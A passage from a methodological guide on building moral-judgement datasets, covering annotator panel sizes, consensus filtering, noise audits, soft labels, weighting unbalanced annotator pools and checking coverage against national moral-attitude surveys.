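*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in real data. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, with three translators for each document. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They counted a ranking as stable if every significant difference between systems in one simulated study had the same direction in another. For the same number of ratings, rankings were consistently more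 stable with one rating per item than with two ratings per item on half as many documents.

They also found that having one translator rate all the systems' versions of a document made rankings much more stable than assigning versions at random, roughly doubling stability for English–German. A harsh translator then marks down every system alike, so the harshness mostly cancels out when the researcher compares them.

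This advice applies when the researcher only wants a ranking, the score is an average over many items, and new items are cheap. It also helps if the annotators have learned to apply the same standard, as these translators had. Riley and colleagues warn that the advice may apply less well to non-experts, and their data had at most three ratings per item. For moral data, it could suit a test of which chatbot gives more acceptable advice across thousands of situations. It would work poorly for building a record of moral opinion, because one label per item doesn't show which judgements other people would dispute.

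New moral scenarios aren't always cheap either, since someone has to write and check them. If preparing an item costs as much as *c* labels, the best number of annotators per item is about

K = √(c × L / I)

If *I* and *L* are equal and an item costs as much as nine labels, the best K is 3. If individual judgements vary four times as much as the real difference does, the best K is 6.

### How the score uses the labels

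Having few annotators per item can also change what an accuracy score means. Suppose a model calls an act wrong and 60% of people agree. The model will match one randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time, the majority of five annotators 68% of the time, and the majority of 100 annotators 98% of the time. These scores differ even though the model and the population are the same, so accuracy scores from datasets with different numbers of annotators per item aren't comparable.

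*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends scoring a model against each annotator separately and averaging the scores. It proves that when there is no single right answer, even one annotator per item gives an unbiased estimate of how well the model serves a random member of the population. More annotators only reduce the estimate's variance. The paper recommends the same method when a right answer exists but obvious mistakes matter more than borderline ones, which is true of many moral questions.

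They also propose a measure called rater equivalence, the size of the smallest human panel whose combined judgement outperforms the model's. This makes the model's score easier to interpret. For example, a model that does about as well as two people might be good enough to sort comments for review but not to replace a panel of ten.

Measures that compare a model's predicted split with people's can be badly misleading when each item has few labels. Suppose 60% of people call an act wrong. If the researcher has one label and measures the absolute difference between that label and the prediction, a model that correctly predicts 60% will be off by 48 points on average. A model that predicts 100% will be off by only 40 points on average, so the overconfident model scores better. Squared differences avoid this problem because the correct prediction has the lowest expected error even with one label.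 Researchers with few labels per item should therefore use squared error or collect more labels.

### Simulations of the trade-off

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used simulations to study larger panels than real datasets contain. They fitted statistical distributions to datasets of human ratings, including one of social media comments rated for toxicity. They then used the distributions to generate any number of simulated human ratings, along with the answers of two imaginary models. One model answered exactly as people do and the other was slightly distorted, so a good test should show that the first is better.

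Five to ten ratings per item were often too few. With 1,000 items, finding a significant difference in average error between models took at least 25 annotators per item, or 25,000 labels in total. When the researchers instead counted the items on which each model came closer to people's average rating, adding items helped more than adding annotators, because a slightly better estimate of an item's average rarely changes which model is closer to it.

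In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to labels with separate categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and between 1 and 500 annotators per item (K). The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result, with the best K for that budget. Accuracy compares majority answers, and total variation compares the full label distributions.

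| Data behind the simulation | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, K = 1 | 1,000 labels, K = 120 |
| DICES, chatbot safety | 1,000 labels, K = 1 | 500 labels, K = 80 |
| D3code, offensive sentences | 2,500 labels, K = 2 | 1,000 labels, K = 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 answers | 250 labels, K = 1 | 250 labels, K = 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 answers | 500 labels, K = 100 | 250 labels, K = 240 |

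For every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 labels, and the option with the fewest labels almost always had more than 10 annotators per item. Based on this, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) advises practitioners to add items when testing whether a model matches the majority, and to add annotators when testing whether it captures the range of opinion.

The rule is reasonable, but the budgets are too optimistic for a moral dataset. These results are for a simulated model whose answers were 30% noise, and real competing models are often much closer in quality. The best designs also contain very few items. DICES needed 500 labels at 80 per item, which is about six conversations, and the last row of the table amounts to a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because the worse model is noisy in the same way on every item. A real model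 might judge lies well and family duties badly, and six scenarios are too few to reveal that.

The advantage of large panels is also less clear than the headline result suggests. In another set of simulations with 2,500 labels in total, the better model scored higher on total variation 86% of the time with one label per item, 77% with 10 and 87% with 250. One label on each of 2,500 items therefore worked about as well as 250 labels on each of 10, and covered far more items. On accuracy, the figure fell from 86% with one label per item to 41% with 100, probably because the two models often tied when there were only 25 items.

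### When the same people label many items

Both sets of simulations treated every label as if it came from a different person. In practice one annotator may label hundreds of items.

In the earlier mixed-model example, annotators' strictness had a variance of 0.3 and the remaining variance was 0.6. Suppose the same five people label all 1,000 items. Their strictness adds 0.3/5, or 0.06, to the variance of the dataset's average, and the rest adds only 0.6/5,000, or 0.00012. Ten thousand more items would make almost no difference, because the same five people would label them. If 250 people labelled 20 items each, the total would still be 5,000 labels, but strictness would add only 0.0012.

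Pandita, Welty and colleagues corrected the simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026). They resampled real labels instead of generating them from a fitted distribution. In one version they chose new annotators for each item, as if nobody labelled more than one item. In the other they kept track of each annotator across items, which is more realistic.

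Tracking annotators weakened the evidence or raised the number of labels needed. On the toxic comments, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, comparing models by accuracy took 2,500 labels instead of 500, and comparing them by average error took 1,000 instead of 500. On DICES, comparing models by accuracy took 5,000 labels, at 40 per item, with or without tracking. But tracking raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045, so the result was only just significant.

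These figures again assume that 30% of the worse model's answers were disturbed at random. At 20%, comparing models by accuracy on DICES took 25,000 labels without tracking, and even 50,000 were not enough with tracking.

The new DICES figure of 5,000 labels is five times the 1,000 in *Forest vs Tree*. Tracking can't explain the increase, since the budget was also 5,000 without it. The two studies generated labels differently and used different methods to make one model worse than the other. A difference this large between two simulations of the same dataset is a good reason not to treat any of these budgets as a target.

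The best K for the toxic comments is especially doubtful, because each comment had only about five real ratings and a simulated panel of 100 repeats those ratings. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five annotators, its results resembled those for the toxic comments. Researchers can help by releasing an anonymous annotator ID with every label, since nobody can otherwise check how much the same people's habits affect the results.

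### Choosing K for a new dataset

These values of K are starting points for a pilot.

| Purpose | Annotators per item | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Find the majority on clear cases | 5 | Close items get a nearly random label |
| Estimate the split on each item | 20 for ±22 points, 100 for ±10 | Precise figures for an unrepresentative pool |
| Put items in order of acceptability | 16 if *r* is 0.2, 6 if it is 0.4 | *r* falls if the final items are more alike than those in the pilot |
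| Train a model to predict splits | 10 to match the split, 20 to 50 to identify contested items | Evidence comes from other kinds of judgement |
| Estimate one group's view of an item | About 96 members of the group | Random panels contain too few members |
| Compare groups across a whole dataset | A few members of each group, with many different people overall | The same few members label everything |
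| Measure polarization across a dataset | About 20, with at least 3 from each group | Small groups drop out |
| Rank models by an average score | 1, with as many items as possible | No record of disagreement |
| Rank models by how well they match the split | 20 or more, with enough items to cover every topic | Too few items to show where a model fails |

Many datasets have several purposes, and it is often better to use two panel sizes than to compromise on one. A researcher might collect 5 labels on each of 1,000 items and 95 more on a random 50 of them, for a total of 9,750 labels. The full set covers the range of situations, and the 50 items with 100 labels each show how far 5 labels can be trusted. Forbes and colleagues did something similar when they had 50 workers label 400 of their rules.

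The items that get extra labels should be chosen at random, rather than because their first five annotators disagreed. If people are split 70–30 on an item, there is about a 17% chance that its first five labels will all agree. Collecting more labels only after disagreement would miss the split on such items, and the dataset would make people seem more united than they are.

A pilot can replace most of these assumptions with measurements:

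1. Draw 40 items at random from the draft dataset, including any that look too obvious or too difficult. Have 50 people from the target population label all of them. At the rates in the earlier budget, this costs about $770.
2. Before looking at the labels, decide which result matters and how stable it has to be. For example, two separate panels should give the same majority label on at least 90% of items.
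3. For K = 5, 10, 15 and 25, draw two panels of that size with nobody in common, and compare their results. Repeat this 1,000 times for each K. Comparing a small panel with all 50 people would make it look better than it is, because its own labels are among the 50.
4. Always draw whole people, with all their labels, so that a strict annotator stays strict on every item.
5. Choose the smallest K that meets the target. If 25 is still too few, use the formulas above to estimate how many more annotators it would take, or settle for a less precise result.
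6. Divide the label budget by K to get N, and check that N items can cover all the planned topics. If they can't, use a small K for most items and a large one for a random subset.

Fifty people are too few to study a small group, so a researcher who wants to compare groups should recruit extra members of small groups for the pilot and run steps 3 to 5 within each group. Reading the items on which the panels most often disagreed also helps, because some will turn out to be badly worded, and rewriting those costs much less than hiring more annotators to label them.

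## Filtering, voting and weighting the labels

Paying for 20 annotators per item achieves little if the researcher then keeps only the most common answer. Many researchers do this, often after deleting the items on which annotators disagreed. Others can redo these steps later only if the dataset includes every label.

### The consensus rules in ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues had separate workers relabel the scenarios that others had written. How many had to agree depended on the task.

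| Part of ETHICS | People judging each item | Rule for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Short everyday scenarios, duty, justice | 5 workers | At least 4 agree |
| Virtue | 3 workers per character trait | All 3 agree |
| Well-being | 7 workers per pair of scenarios | A majority supports the ranking |
| Long everyday scenarios from Reddit | At least 100 votes | At least 95% of votes give the same verdict |

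The ranking rule is the loosest. A pair that divides people evenly has a 50% chance of passing, because only four of the seven workers need to support the writer's order.

The votes counted under the Reddit rule are not separate verdicts, even though the rule looks the strictest. Hendrycks and colleagues added up the upvotes on all comments that gave the same verdict, so one popular comment could supply most of the 100 votes. People also tend to see popular comments first, which may influence how they vote.

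### What a four-of-five filter lets through

Five people can answer a yes/no question in 32 ways, and in 12 of these at least four people agree. An item that divides the population evenly therefore passes the filter 12/32, or 37.5%, of the time. More generally, if a share *p* of the population would call an act wrong, the chance of passing is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁵ + 5(1 − p)⁴p

The table compares this filter with the other two agreement rules, assuming that each rule uses independent people drawn at random from the population.

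| Opinion in the population | Passes 4 of 5 | Share of those passing with the less common answer | Passes 3 of 3 | Passes 95 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 37.5% | No majority | 25% | Under 0.1% |
| 60–40 | 42% | 21% | 28% | Under 0.1% |
| 70–30 | 56% | 6% | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| 80–20 | 74% | 1% | 52% | Under 0.1% |
| 90–10 | 92% | Under 0.1% | 73% | 6% |

An item that divides people evenly looks settled once it passes the filter. On average, 83% of its five labels agree, and after the researcher reduces them to one answer, the item looks the same as one about an obvious theft.

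Suppose a draft dataset has 600 items that split people 90–10, 200 that split them 70–30 and 200 that split them evenly. About 738 will pass the filter, and a quarter of those will be items that split people 70–30 or evenly. A model that always gave the population's majority answer, and guessed on the even splits, would score about 94%, so differences between models that score above that level would mean little.

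The same threshold is much more effective with more annotators. If 16 of 20 people must agree, an evenly divided item passes 1% of the time, a 70–30 item 24%, and a 90–10 item 96%.

### Clear test items and missing disputes

Filtering makes sense for a test of whether a model recognises plain wrongdoing. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that some benchmark items had no stable best answer. These items are poor for ranking models because scoring treats every label as correct. They may still be usable for training, where errors average out over many examples.

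Filtering also removes annotators' mistakes, which are common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. A researcher who kept every disagreement as a sign of moral diversity would record some mistakes as moral views.

Keeping only clear cases removes the disputed questions, which may be where a model most needs testing. Russo and colleagues found that models have trouble with divisive dilemmas, and a test made only of clear cases would have missed this.

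Hendrycks and colleagues kept about 1,000 Reddit posts on which between 40% and 60% of votes favoured one verdict, to check whether models were less certain about divisive posts than about clear ones. Given one post of each kind, the best of three models was less certain about the divisive one 69% of the time. The other two were at 56% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. So the 2020 models that did well on clear posts had learned little about how to tell them from divisive ones.

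A filter also measures agreement only within the annotator pool. In Haidt and colleagues' Philadelphia interviews, 10% of higher-class adults and 80% of lower-class adults wanted someone to stop or punish a family for eating its dead dog. If a researcher put that question to five annotators and kept the item when at least four agreed, it would pass 92% of the time with higher-class annotators, almost always with the answer "no", and 74% of the time with lower-class annotators, almost always with the answer "yes". With annotators drawn from an equal mix of both groups, it would pass only 39% of the time. Items pass more often when annotators are alike, which makes it easier to mistake a local view for a universal one.

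Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation in *The Consensus Trap*. They object to treating low disagreement as a measure of quality and argue that fear of losing pay pushes workers towards compliance, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

A researcher who filters should at least report what the filter removed. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) dropped 1,161 of 8,800 questions about blame and responsibility because two experts had answered them differently. It reports that the broad mix of question types stayed similar after filtering, but the frequencies of the answers changed. For a moral dataset, comparing topics before and after filtering would show whether, for example, most of the items about religion had been removed.

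### Noise audits

Instead of deleting every disputed item, a researcher can try to work out which labels are mistakes. The idea of a noise audit comes from work on professional judgement by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. As *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) explains, they define bias as error in a consistent direction and noise as unwanted variation between judgements that should be identical. They divide noise into two parts:

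system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise occurs when some judges are consistently harsher than others, and pattern noise when judges react differently to particular cases. Calling a difference between two judges "noise" assumes that one of them is wrong. That assumption is reasonable for two doctors outlining the same tumour, since their outlines should match, but two people judging whether a parent may read a daughter's messages don't have to agree.

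*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) tried two ways of finding noise in three datasets where people had marked the moral values expressed in tweets, news articles and Reddit comments.

The first measures disagreement about a whole item by its entropy:

−Σ P(label) × log P(label)

where P(label) is the share of the item's labels that gave that answer. Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same label and highest when everyone chooses a different one. The researchers removed the items with the highest entropy, along with all their labels.

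The second looks for single labels that seem out of place. The researchers used an embedding model to measure the distance between texts, then calculated a silhouette coefficient for each label:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is the text's average distance from other texts with the same label, and *b* is its average distance from texts with the nearest different label. If an annotator labels a tweet as loyalty, but it averages 0.8 from other loyalty tweets and 0.5 from harm tweets, the coefficient is (0.5 − 0.8)/0.8, or about −0.38. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring labels but kept other annotators' labels on the same text.

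Removing out-of-place labels improved classification on all three datasets. Removing disputed items helped clearly with the tweets, slightly with the Reddit comments and not at all with the news articles, where each annotator had looked for just one assigned value. If one annotator highlighted a sentence for care and another for authority, they appeared to disagree, although neither had been asked about the other's value.

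These gains are probably overstated. Mokhberian and colleagues filtered each dataset before dividing it into training and test data, so the filtered models were also tested on cleaner data. As a control, they removed the same amount of data at random, which accounts for the smaller training set but not for the easier test. It would be better to filter only the training data and test on unfiltered labels.

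The silhouette method is also risky for moral verdicts. If 5% of annotators think eating meat is wrong and label every such item that way, their labels will conflict with the "acceptable" labels that nearly everyone else gave similar texts. The method would tend to delete these labels as errors, even though they express a coherent moral position. Mokhberian and colleagues warn about deleting the labels of particular groups and suggest keeping the groups balanced when removing labels, or giving priority to keeping minorities' labels. It is safer to use the method to list labels for someone to check.

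### Majority votes, averages and distributions

A researcher who keeps a disputed item must still decide how to store its labels. Suppose ten annotators rate an action from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable) and answer 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5 and 5.

| Method | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Unacceptable | Four of the ten people |
| Average | 2.7, close to neutral | That nobody was neutral |
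| Label distribution | 40%, 20%, 0%, 10%, 30% | Who gave which answer |
| Model of each annotator | Ten predicted answers | People outside the pool |

A classifier produces a probability for each answer, so it is straightforward to train one on a distribution of answers, called a soft label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that soft labels are the natural target when people disagree systematically. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), models trained on soft labels were closer to annotators' distributions (a distance of 0.36) than models trained on majority votes (0.57).

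The benefit on moral anecdotes was smaller. Lourie and colleagues trained the same language model on majority verdicts from Scruples and on the full shares of votes, called soft labels. They measured error by cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the answers people chose. Soft labels reduced it from 1.043 to 1.027, which closed only about 5% of the gap to 0.735, the researchers' estimate for a perfect predictor of the vote shares. Most of the difficulty lay in understanding the stories. Counting every vote as a separate training example didn't help, probably because anecdotes with thousands of votes dominated the training.

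Training on soft labels can also make a model overpredict disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (November 2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels brought models closer to annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models marked more comments as contested than the annotators had, and they identified the contested ones only slightly better than a simple method based on word frequencies. Their ordinary classification scores barely changed, so a researcher who checked only those scores would have missed both the improvement on contested comments and the decline on unanimous ones.

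Publishing the full distribution of labels is best for a moral dataset, because anyone who wants a majority vote can calculate it from the distribution. But a model trained on the distribution needs separate tests on clear and contested items.

### Predicting individual annotators and groups

Annotators can split 60–40 on two items for different reasons. On one item, the 40% may be people who are strict about everything, and on the other they may be people who share a religion. A model that predicts each annotator's answers can learn this difference, which the label distribution doesn't show.

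Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, built such a model for 23 trained annotators who had marked moral values in about 35,000 tweets. For each value, a language model calculates a score for three answers: the tweet expresses the virtue, expresses the vice or does neither. The simpler version then adjusts the scores for the annotator:

score for annotator *j* = score for the tweet + adjustment for annotator *j*

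An annotator who often sees betrayal where others don't gets a positive adjustment for the betrayal label on every tweet. A more flexible version gives each annotator a separate set of weights, which allows for someone who is quick to see betrayal in tweets about the police but not in tweets about a hurricane.

A standard model scored 62.6 out of 100 on individual labels. The simple adjustment raised this to 66.8 and the flexible version to 72.8. The standard model was bound to score lower on this measure because it gives everyone the same answer, but the size of the gain shows that much of the disagreement came from stable personal patterns rather than random carelessness.

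The patterns may not all reflect moral views. Some annotators had no tweets in common, which makes it hard to separate their labelling habits from the tweets they received. Ren and colleagues also tested the model on new tweets but not on new annotators.

The same limitation affected LeWiDi-2025, a competition on predicting disagreement about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* that the three best systems first predicted individual answers and then combined them into a distribution. Examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped the winning system greatly, while age, gender and other demographic traits made almost no difference. Another team's system benefited from knowing nationality and ethnicity. Even the winner learned little about each person on the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators. It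 mispredicted 28.9% of individual answers, against 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

Modelling groups of annotators is a compromise between training one model for everyone and one for each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped annotators by how often they agreed with each other, and predicted labels better than majority voting or a separate model for each annotator. Grouping by agreement rather than demographics also avoids assuming that people of the same age or race think alike.

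Demographic groups are still useful for seeing whose views a majority vote removes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled each group's judgements of whether material was safe. Most groups consistently judged some material unsafe that the overall majority had called safe. Training a model on majority labels would leave out these objections.

Xu and Jurgens warn that predictions for a group with few annotators may reflect stereotypes and hide differences within the group. They report that the most successful methods share information between annotators, so the estimate for someone with few labels stays close to the general pattern. This makes the estimates more stable but pulls an unusual person's predicted views towards everyone else's.

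### Weighting an unbalanced pool

If a group is too small in the annotator pool, a researcher can give its labels more weight. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators belong to group A and 10 to group B, and 30% of A and 90% of B call an act wrong. The unweighted share is

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90% = 36%

so the majority label is "not wrong". If the target population is 60% A and 40% B, the share should be

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 90% = 54%

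and the majority label becomes "wrong". Nobody's answer has changed.

To get this result from the individual labels, the researcher gives each annotator a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. The weight is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, for A and 0.4/0.1, or 4, for B, so each member of B counts six times as much as each member of A.

This makes the result depend heavily on ten people. A rule of thumb from the survey statistician Leslie Kish estimates the effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would give equally precise results:

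(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / 200 = 50

By this rule, the 100 annotators give as much information as a random sample of 50. The rule assumes that the groups answer alike, but here they don't. Nearly all members of B give the same answer, so the margin of error on the 54% is about 9 points, instead of the 14 that a random sample of 50 would give. If an item split both groups evenly, the loss of precision would be as large as the rule predicts.

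Weighting works badly on single items with few labels. If each item has five annotators from this pool, 59% of items will have no annotator from B, and weighting cannot change their labels. Another 33% will have exactly one, whose weight of 4 exceeds the other four's combined weight of about 2.7, so that one person decides the label even when the other four disagree. Weights are therefore better used for averages over many items, for training a model, or for items with large panels.

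Researchers should also calculate weights before they filter. In the example, the act would pass a four-of-five filter in the unweighted pool 47% of the time. When it passed, it would be labelled "not wrong" 87% of the time, the opposite of the population's majority view.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested weighting in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets. The simulated population had equal numbers of two types of people, one more likely than the other to find tweets offensive. The researchers removed half of the labels from the more easily offended type and trained a model on what was left. They then tried copying that type's remaining labels to restore the balance.

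The unbalanced pool hardly affected how well models classified tweets as offensive or not, but it distorted the probabilities they gave, and the distortion grew as the two types differed more. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss this distortion. Copying the labels corrected it for offensive language, but not reliably for hate speech, which was much rarer. The simulation's conditions favoured weighting, because the two types were the only source of systematic differences between people and the researchers knew everyone's type.

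### Views that nobody in the pool holds

Weighting only adjusts how much each collected answer counts. If a group makes up 5% of the population and none of the annotator pool, its weight would be 0.05/0, which is undefined. Researchers often merge such a group with a similar one. This assumes that the two groups would answer alike, which researchers can't test with the data they have.

The same problem can occur inside a group that is present. Suppose the ten members of B in the pool are all young graduates, and older members of B would judge the act differently. Weighting makes the ten graduates stand for 40% of the population, including those older members. The weighted pool would match the population's shares of A and B but misrepresent B's views.

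Adding age and education to the weights helps only if the pool contains some older members of B without degrees. Eckman and colleagues note that weighting reduces bias only when the traits it uses are related to the labels, and that researchers often don't know which traits are. The Sentience Institute weighted its two samples to the census, and they still differed on most questions.

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that recruitment can exclude relevant perspectives before anyone votes or averages. If no annotator thinks that lending money at interest is wrong, that view's share of the labels is zero under any set of weights. Recording it requires recruiting people who hold it.

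## Checking whether a dataset covers the moral views it claims

Researchers will recruit people who hold a missing view only if somebody notices the gap. The team that built the dataset may not notice, because it chose the topics, the question and the annotators. An outsider can check much of the dataset's coverage with the published files, a good national survey and some new labels.

The outsider should start by writing the team's claim in one sentence that names the people and situations it covers. For example, Park and colleagues say that although their annotators all came from the United States or United Kingdom, the pool "still captures meaningful diversity", because people varied in age, gender, education, politics and region. These traits describe the annotators but don't show that their moral views vary as much as those of the two populations. The list also leaves out religion and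 race.

### People, situations and moral views

A dataset covers people well if the annotator pool includes each group in the target population roughly in proportion to its size, with enough members to show how views differ within the group. It covers situations well if it includes the kinds of behaviour the claim is about. It covers moral views well if each position appears in it about as often as people hold that position.

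Good coverage of one kind doesn't guarantee the others. A perfectly representative national sample could label 1,000 scenarios about littering and jumping queues, but the labels wouldn't show what those people think about abortion. A dataset could also include every controversial topic but have labels only from students at a single university.

Asking the right people the right question may not be enough for a dataset to cover their moral views. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that 47% of American adults consider having an abortion morally wrong and 52% do not. If a researcher collected these answers but published only the majority label, the dataset would record abortion as "not wrong" and omit the view of nearly half of American adults.

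### What researchers disclose about annotators

Outsiders usually have little information for checking a dataset's coverage. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details reported about 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. On a separate set of papers, the model's answers matched the researchers' final answers about as closely as the researchers' individual answers had matched one another.

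| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers gave it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Instructions complete enough to repeat the task | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Any training | 18.7% |
| Education (2022–2025 only) | 47.0% |
| Country of residence (2022–2025 only) | 14.7% |
| Gender (2022–2025 only) | 8.3% |
| Age (2022–2025 only) | 7.3% |
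| Political orientation (2022–2025 only) | 0.7% |

The education figure is probably too high. The prompt told the model to count education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts, which was true of over a third of recent tasks. The audit also had no category for race, religion or income, so it can't show how often papers disclose them.

Most of these tasks had nothing to do with morality, and an annotator's age hardly matters for a task such as marking verbs. But Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers on subjective topics such as hate speech and bias were not systematically better at disclosure overall. Only 14 of the 2,667 tasks handled disagreements by keeping the distribution of labels. Some researchers may have collected details they didn't publish, but outsiders can't use those.

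A major group of language-processing conferences introduced a checklist for authors in 2022. Reporting was already improving before then, and it improved more slowly afterwards. The share of tasks with usable instructions doubled from 20% in 2018–2021 to 40% in 2022–2025, but the earlier improvement makes it hard to credit the checklist.

Trager and colleagues disclosed more about their annotators than most researchers do. They surveyed the five graduate students on traits such as individualism and attitudes to social hierarchy, and reported that the group leaned liberal, came from households with above-average incomes and had more formal education than most people. Readers can use these details to judge which views are likely to be missing, though the group is still not representative.

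### Counting people and publishing the files

An outsider should also check how evenly each group's members shared the labelling. A simple measure of this is the effective number of annotators:

1 / (sum of each person's squared share of the group's labels)

If ten people label equally, the result is 10. If one of them supplies 70% of the labels and the other nine share the rest equally, the result is 1 / (0.49 + 0.01), or 2. For estimating the group's average strictness, those labels are about as useful as labels from two people.

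This calculation needs a code for each annotator, which many datasets lack. A team that wants outsiders to be able to check its work should publish:

- every label as the annotator gave it, before any vote or average, including "it depends" and refusals to answer;
- a random code for each person that stays the same across all batches and tasks, so that readers can also see who wrote the items they labelled;
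- each person's demographic answers, in bands broad enough to protect their identity;
- the exact question, instructions, examples and screening tests, with screenshots;
- the items, labels and people that the team excluded, with the reason for each;
- the dates, platform, country settings and pay.

If some excluded items are too private or disturbing to publish, the team can instead publish counts of them by topic and reason for exclusion.

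### Comparing the topics with an outside list

A list of moral topics written by the dataset's own team will have the same gaps as the dataset, so someone checking it from outside the team needs a list from another source. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) reproduces 19 moral topics from the World Values Survey, including bribery, dodging fares, divorce, suicide, political violence and parents beating children. Evans and Corichi asked about 15 behaviours, among them eating meat, gambling, spanking children and being extremely rich. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* covers 20, including cloning, wearing fur and having a baby outside marriage.

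All three lists include the death penalty and helping ill people to die. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left both out of ETHICS, and they state that the dataset is not for testing moral dilemmas. But a developer who used ETHICS to show that a model understands Americans' moral views in general would miss two subjects on which Americans are deeply divided.

These surveys also have gaps. Half of Gallup's behaviours concern sex, marriage or having children, and none concerns friends or colleagues. Evans and Corichi left out acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as stealing, and acts that nearly everyone accepts, such as asking for directions. A second list should therefore cover ordinary life. The categories in a national time-use survey would work well because they include paid work, housework, shopping, childcare, looking after adults, worship and volunteering.

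The outsider can then sort a random sample of items by topic. If none of 300 items concerns a topic, the topic probably makes up less than 1% of the dataset, because the upper 95% confidence limit on its share is about 3 divided by the number of items read. But 1% of a 130,000-item dataset is 1,300 items, so it is worth searching the whole dataset for relevant words before calling a topic absent.

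An item should count towards a topic only if annotators have to judge that topic. "I forgot to call my sister after her divorce" is about keeping in touch, so even a hundred items like it would not show whether people think divorce is wrong. Whoever checks the dataset should also note how the labels are split within each topic. If every item about religion describes someone mocking a believer, the dataset includes the topic but misses the disagreements that matter to religious people.

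Topics can also disappear during collection because of the instructions given to writers, workers' refusals or a consensus filter. Outsiders can read the instructions for ETHICS, but they can't measure the losses from refusals and filtering without the raw data.

### Anchor items

An anchor item is a question copied word for word from a representative survey and given to the annotator pool. If the pool's answers differ clearly from the survey's, the pool doesn't represent the population on that question, even if its demographics match. A dozen anchor items take about two minutes to answer, so giving them to 400 people would cost about $270 at the rates in the earlier budget.

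Good anchor items divide groups. Evans and Corichi found that 93% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats consider extramarital affairs wrong, so a question about affairs would barely detect a pool with too many Democrats. A question about abortion would detect it, because 71% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats consider abortion wrong. It is best to include items that divide people in opposite directions, because questions only about sex would make a young, liberal pool look permissive about everything. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to object to being extremely rich (29% to 7%). Adults under 30 are also more likely to object to it than those over 65 (33% to 10%), but less likely to object to pornography (45% to 67%).

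In May 2026, for example, Gallup asked 1,001 randomly selected American adults by telephone whether various behaviours were morally acceptable or morally wrong (Gallup, *Values and Beliefs*, 2026). The margin of error was 4 percentage points. Suppose a researcher asks 400 crowd workers three of these questions. The workers' answers below are invented.

| Behaviour | Acceptable, Gallup | Acceptable, crowd workers | Difference |
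|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 49% | 63% | +14 ± 6 |
| Death penalty | 52% | 40% | −12 ± 6 |
| Gambling | 57% | 60% | +3 ± 6 |

For abortion, the margin on the workers' answer is 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 400), or 4.7 points. The margin on the difference combines this with Gallup's:

√(4.7² + 4²) ≈ 6.2

The pool is therefore clearly more accepting of abortion than the public and less accepting of the death penalty. Both differences could arise because the pool has too many Democrats. Gallup found Democrats 55 percentage points more likely than Republicans to accept abortion and 43 points less likely to accept the death penalty. If Democrats replaced Republicans in a quarter of the pool, acceptance of abortion would rise by about 14 points (0.25 × 55) and acceptance of the death penalty would fall by about 11. The researcher can test this explanation by weighting the pool to match the public's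 party mix and comparing again.

The gambling result doesn't show that the pool matches the public, because the true difference could be anywhere from −3 to 9 points. To claim a match to within 5 points, the researcher needs the whole range to lie between −5 and 5. Gallup's margin is 4 points, so even an enormous pool's result would have to be within 1 point of Gallup's. Evans and Corichi's surveys, of 3,605 and 8,937 adults, would allow a stricter test.

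Small differences in wording can make the comparison misleading. Gallup reports that 57% of Americans find gambling morally acceptable. Evans and Corichi report 20%, but their respondents could also answer "not a moral issue", and 50% did. A researcher who offered workers Gallup's two options and compared the results with Evans and Corichi's "acceptable" figure would find a large difference, mostly because the answer options were different.

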